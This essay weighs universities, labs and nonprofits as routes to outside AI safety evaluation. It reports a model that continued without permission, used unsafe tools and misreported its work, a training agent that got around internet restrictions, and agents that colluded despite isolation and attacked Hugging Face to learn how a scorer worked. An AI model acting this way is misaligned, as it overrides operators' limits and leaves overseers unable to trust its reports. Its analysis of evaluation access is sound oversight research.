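OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for complex work with little human help. In September, internal tests showed that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorized limits. The company shelved the release, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

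A professor couldn't have tested the unreleased model without OpenAI's permission, and couldn't have canceled its release even after getting the same results. Outside researchers would have encountered the problem in October at the earliest, at the same time as customers.

OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and announced the result, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the bar was. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so the company had commercial reasons to listen to its safety staff. The decision shows that a laboratory's safety staff can stop a release under those conditions. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a dangerous model were also a very good product.

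Release tests also come too late for some dangers. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Outsiders learned of it on September 25, when OpenAI announced it.

CHAI's researchers described a similar trade-off years before companies sold agents like Astra. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and others showed that a machine that infers what people want can serve an imperfect person better by disobeying. In 2020 Russell concluded that economic pressure toward efficiency would tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions. The academics had identified the general problem, but only OpenAI could find out how severe it was in Astra. It is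 unknown whether the 2017 paper influenced OpenAI's tests.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, required OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

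METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. An outsider might have learned something from the traces the agents left on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI held the transcripts that contained the agents' reasons.

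METR's investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits in those six days. That is almost half of the roughly $860,000 a year that Open Philanthropy's computing grant provides on average to Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley group. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit for its models tenfold. METR published its findings on August 26, about six weeks after the period it studied. A university team could have posted a preprint just as quickly if it had been given the data.

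Their access had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the parties agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work, both of which matter for preventing another attack. The Decoder reports that shortly before the visit, METR had called for investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedies address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

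METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A professor who never expected an invitation would feel less of that pressure but wouldn't have seen the transcripts.

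It is harder to name a university result from 2025 or 2026 with such a well-documented effect on a laboratory. The nearest well-known case is *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025 by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others. It is only partly academic, because Evans's nonprofit, Truthful AI, led the work with university collaborators, though Evans is also affiliated with CHAI. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

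The researchers used OpenAI's public service for customizing models, so they didn't need inside access to discover the fault. That June, OpenAI researchers published a study that traced the behavior to a pattern inside the model and reversed it with a little more training. The outside researchers clearly changed what OpenAI studied, but it is less clear that they changed how it trains its products. There may be better examples that aren't public, because a company that fixes a fault after a student reports it doesn't have to say who found it.

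### Three ways to let more people in

Shared computing is the least controversial remedy. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, offering researchers computing time and other resources, some donated by companies. It also put $9 million into a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers run experiments inside open models too large for their own computers. Such programs help with models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but they wouldn't have given anyone access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

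Legal protection would help people test models that companies sell access to but don't release. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break the company's terms of use and lose their account, and may also worry about being sued. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. That October, US copyright officials rejected a request to exempt such research from a law against bypassing digital locks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules. Protection therefore depends partly on what the model's maker has signed.

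The third remedy, embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories, developed quickly in late 2026. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some dangers depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't check by questioning a chatbot.

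The arrangements vary a lot, even within one company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Where | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, with a Redwood researcher | OpenAI, six days in July and August 2026 | Records of one incident | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
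| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic, 2026 | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and test results | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |

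OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two evaluators besides Apollo and METR: Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models, and Transluce, which Steinhardt co-founded. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers considered this program much weaker. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected the relationships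 to deepen.

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its own limits essential. Describing those limits doesn't replace the missing evidence, but it lets readers discount the conclusions accordingly.

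None of the evaluators the two companies have named is a university. Part of the reason is probably that Apollo is sending six people for four months, and few professors could release that many students from their own projects. Many universities would also struggle to accept the terms SecureBio has, because doctoral theses are normally public and these universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. A center's graduates could more easily join an evaluator or, like Steinhardt, help found one.

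### Who is free to speak

METR routinely keeps secrets and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report.

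Employees have even less freedom. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators.

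A tenured professor can criticize a company without permission, but usually knows only what the company has made public. METR's agreement with Anthropic is the most promising attempt to combine inside knowledge with freedom to publish. The agreement is new, and it won't be properly tested until METR has a finding that Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

### Paul Berg's warning

CHAI has quoted the biochemist Paul Berg in support of the academic route. In 1975 Berg helped organize the Asilomar conference in California, where scientists agreed on precautions for the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. Looking back in *Nature* in 2008, he advised "scientists from publicly-funded institutions" to work with the wider public on regulating a new technology as early as possible. Once corporate scientists begin to dominate the research, he wrote, "it will simply be too late."

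The argument is that publicly paid scientists lose less when a rule slows a technology down. It made sense in 1975, when universities and government institutes did most of the relevant research. Public money also helped enforce the precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and institutions had to follow them to keep its grants.

Neither condition holds for frontier AI. Companies already train the most capable models, so Berg's warning, taken literally, implies that it is too late. They also fund those models themselves, so a public agency can't restrain them by threatening to withdraw a grant. His remark better supports founding centers early, as Berkeley did in 2016, than expecting a center to restrain the industry now.

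CHAI doesn't fit Berg's description very well either. Berkeley is a public university, but the center has relied mainly on gifts, most of them from a single funder. Companies also employ eight of its 18 known former students. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism of the company, even without pressure from anyone there. Professors who split their time between a university and a laboratory have a more obvious conflict of interest.

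METR is stricter about company money than some university groups. It doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier laboratories, though it uses large amounts of free computing that the companies provide. NYU's alignment group accepted $25,000 from Microsoft, a small sum for a university, but METR would presumably have turned it down.

Some evaluators have much closer ties to the companies they examine. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the laboratory they assess. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the work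 looked a lot like contract work.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, "as always," since someone has to pay the evaluators. Universities have an advantage because a professor's salary doesn't depend on the next assessment. But a center's research budget may depend on a few donors, who may also fund the nonprofits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given money to CHAI and MIRI, and METR thanks it for recommending grants. When people from all three agree that a danger is serious, outsiders can't treat their opinions as fully independent.

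### Questions that companies have little reason to ask

A university has economists, lawyers and philosophers who don't work on any company's product. CHAI's work on making decisions for several people, which Russell described in 2020, shows what this breadth can add. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a fair-minded planner combining a group's preferences should maximize a weighted sum of the members' welfare, with weights that stay fixed. His theorem assumes that the members agree about how likely different events are, but countries or companies sharing an AI system often won't.

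Andrew Critch, Russell and others worked out what happens when they disagree. If the parties strike a bargain in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, the weights shift toward whoever predicted events better:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that party gave to what happened

Suppose two countries with equal say build a system together. Country A thinks the chance of drought is 80%, and country B thinks it is 20%. If the drought comes, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so A now has 80% of the say. If it doesn't come, B has 80%. By its own forecast, each country expects to have 68% of the say on average (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), so both may prefer this to a permanent equal split.

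This rule could make it easier for rivals to share a system instead of racing to build their own. An obvious objection is that the country that failed to predict the drought may be the one that most needs help. Computer scientists can derive the rule, but whether anyone should accept it is a question for philosophers, lawyers and the people affected. Laboratories do hire such people, but they have less reason to study how a company should give up control of its own system, and the answer is of little use to an evaluator with six weeks to check a model.

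Professors also have some public authority as trusted government advisers, but so do nonprofits. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive to testify in 2025. None of the three routes can compel a company to do anything. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator might never see. The court will also need experts to explain them, and a professor with no ties to the company would be a credible choice.

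### Do the routes add up?

Supporters of academic centers often say that each route makes the others more valuable. METR's investigation gives one reason to agree. The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had been deceptive. Better methods for supervising AI analysts would have helped. A university group can develop such methods on public models and publish them, and METR could then use them on records that the university will never see.

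Universities, laboratories and nonprofits can also compete for people and money. A graduate who joins an evaluation organization doesn't become a professor, and money donated to one institution can't go to another. Whether another dollar does more good at a university depends on what is currently scarce, which could be methods, people or access.

Even when the routes help one another, adding up their separate claims can count the same result more than once. Suppose a student invents a test for deception, an evaluator uses it inside a laboratory, and the laboratory fixes the fault the test reveals. The university, the evaluator and the laboratory can each truthfully say that this single fix wouldn't have happened without them.

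Rohin Shah's move from CHAI to DeepMind's safety team illustrates how to divide credit between the center and the lab. Suppose his later safety work is worth 100 units, and that it would have been worth 70 if he had gone to DeepMind without CHAI, 50 if he had trained at CHAI but worked somewhere else, and 30 if he had done neither. These numbers are invented, but the last one shouldn't be zero, because he had already decided to work on safety before he joined CHAI.

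CHAI's counterfactual impact is 100 − 70 = 30 units, and DeepMind's is 100 − 50 = 50. They add up to 80, although the two organizations together raised the total by only 70. A standard solution from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each one adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- CHAI: ½ × (50 − 30) + ½ × (100 − 70) = 25
- DeepMind: ½ × (70 − 30) + ½ × (100 − 50) = 45

These shares add up to exactly 70. Changing the assumptions shows how far off the simple sum can be.

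| Assumption | Neither | CHAI only | DeepMind only | Both | Separate impacts added | Shapley shares (CHAI, DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps somewhat | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 80 | 25, 45 |
| Both are necessary | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 140 | 35, 35 |
| Either is nearly enough | 30 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 35, 35 |

When a gain requires both organizations, adding up the impact of each one measured separately gives twice the real gain. When either organization could achieve nearly as much alone, the sum is less than a third of the real gain, because each seems dispensable as long as the other exists. An evaluator who checks only for double counting would miss this undercount.

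Each organization's share of the credit also depends on who else the evaluator counts. Shah contributed more than either organization, and perhaps so did the supervisor who let him change fields. If DeepMind would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, Shah's work added less than his output suggests, and everyone gets less credit.

For a donor deciding whether to support CHAI, the relevant figure in the first case is the 30 units that would disappear without the center, minus whatever the same money could have achieved elsewhere, because DeepMind will exist either way. The donor doesn't need the Shapley value, which is useful for purposes such as comparing what universities, laboratories and nonprofits have each contributed to the field, where the shares have to add up to the whole.
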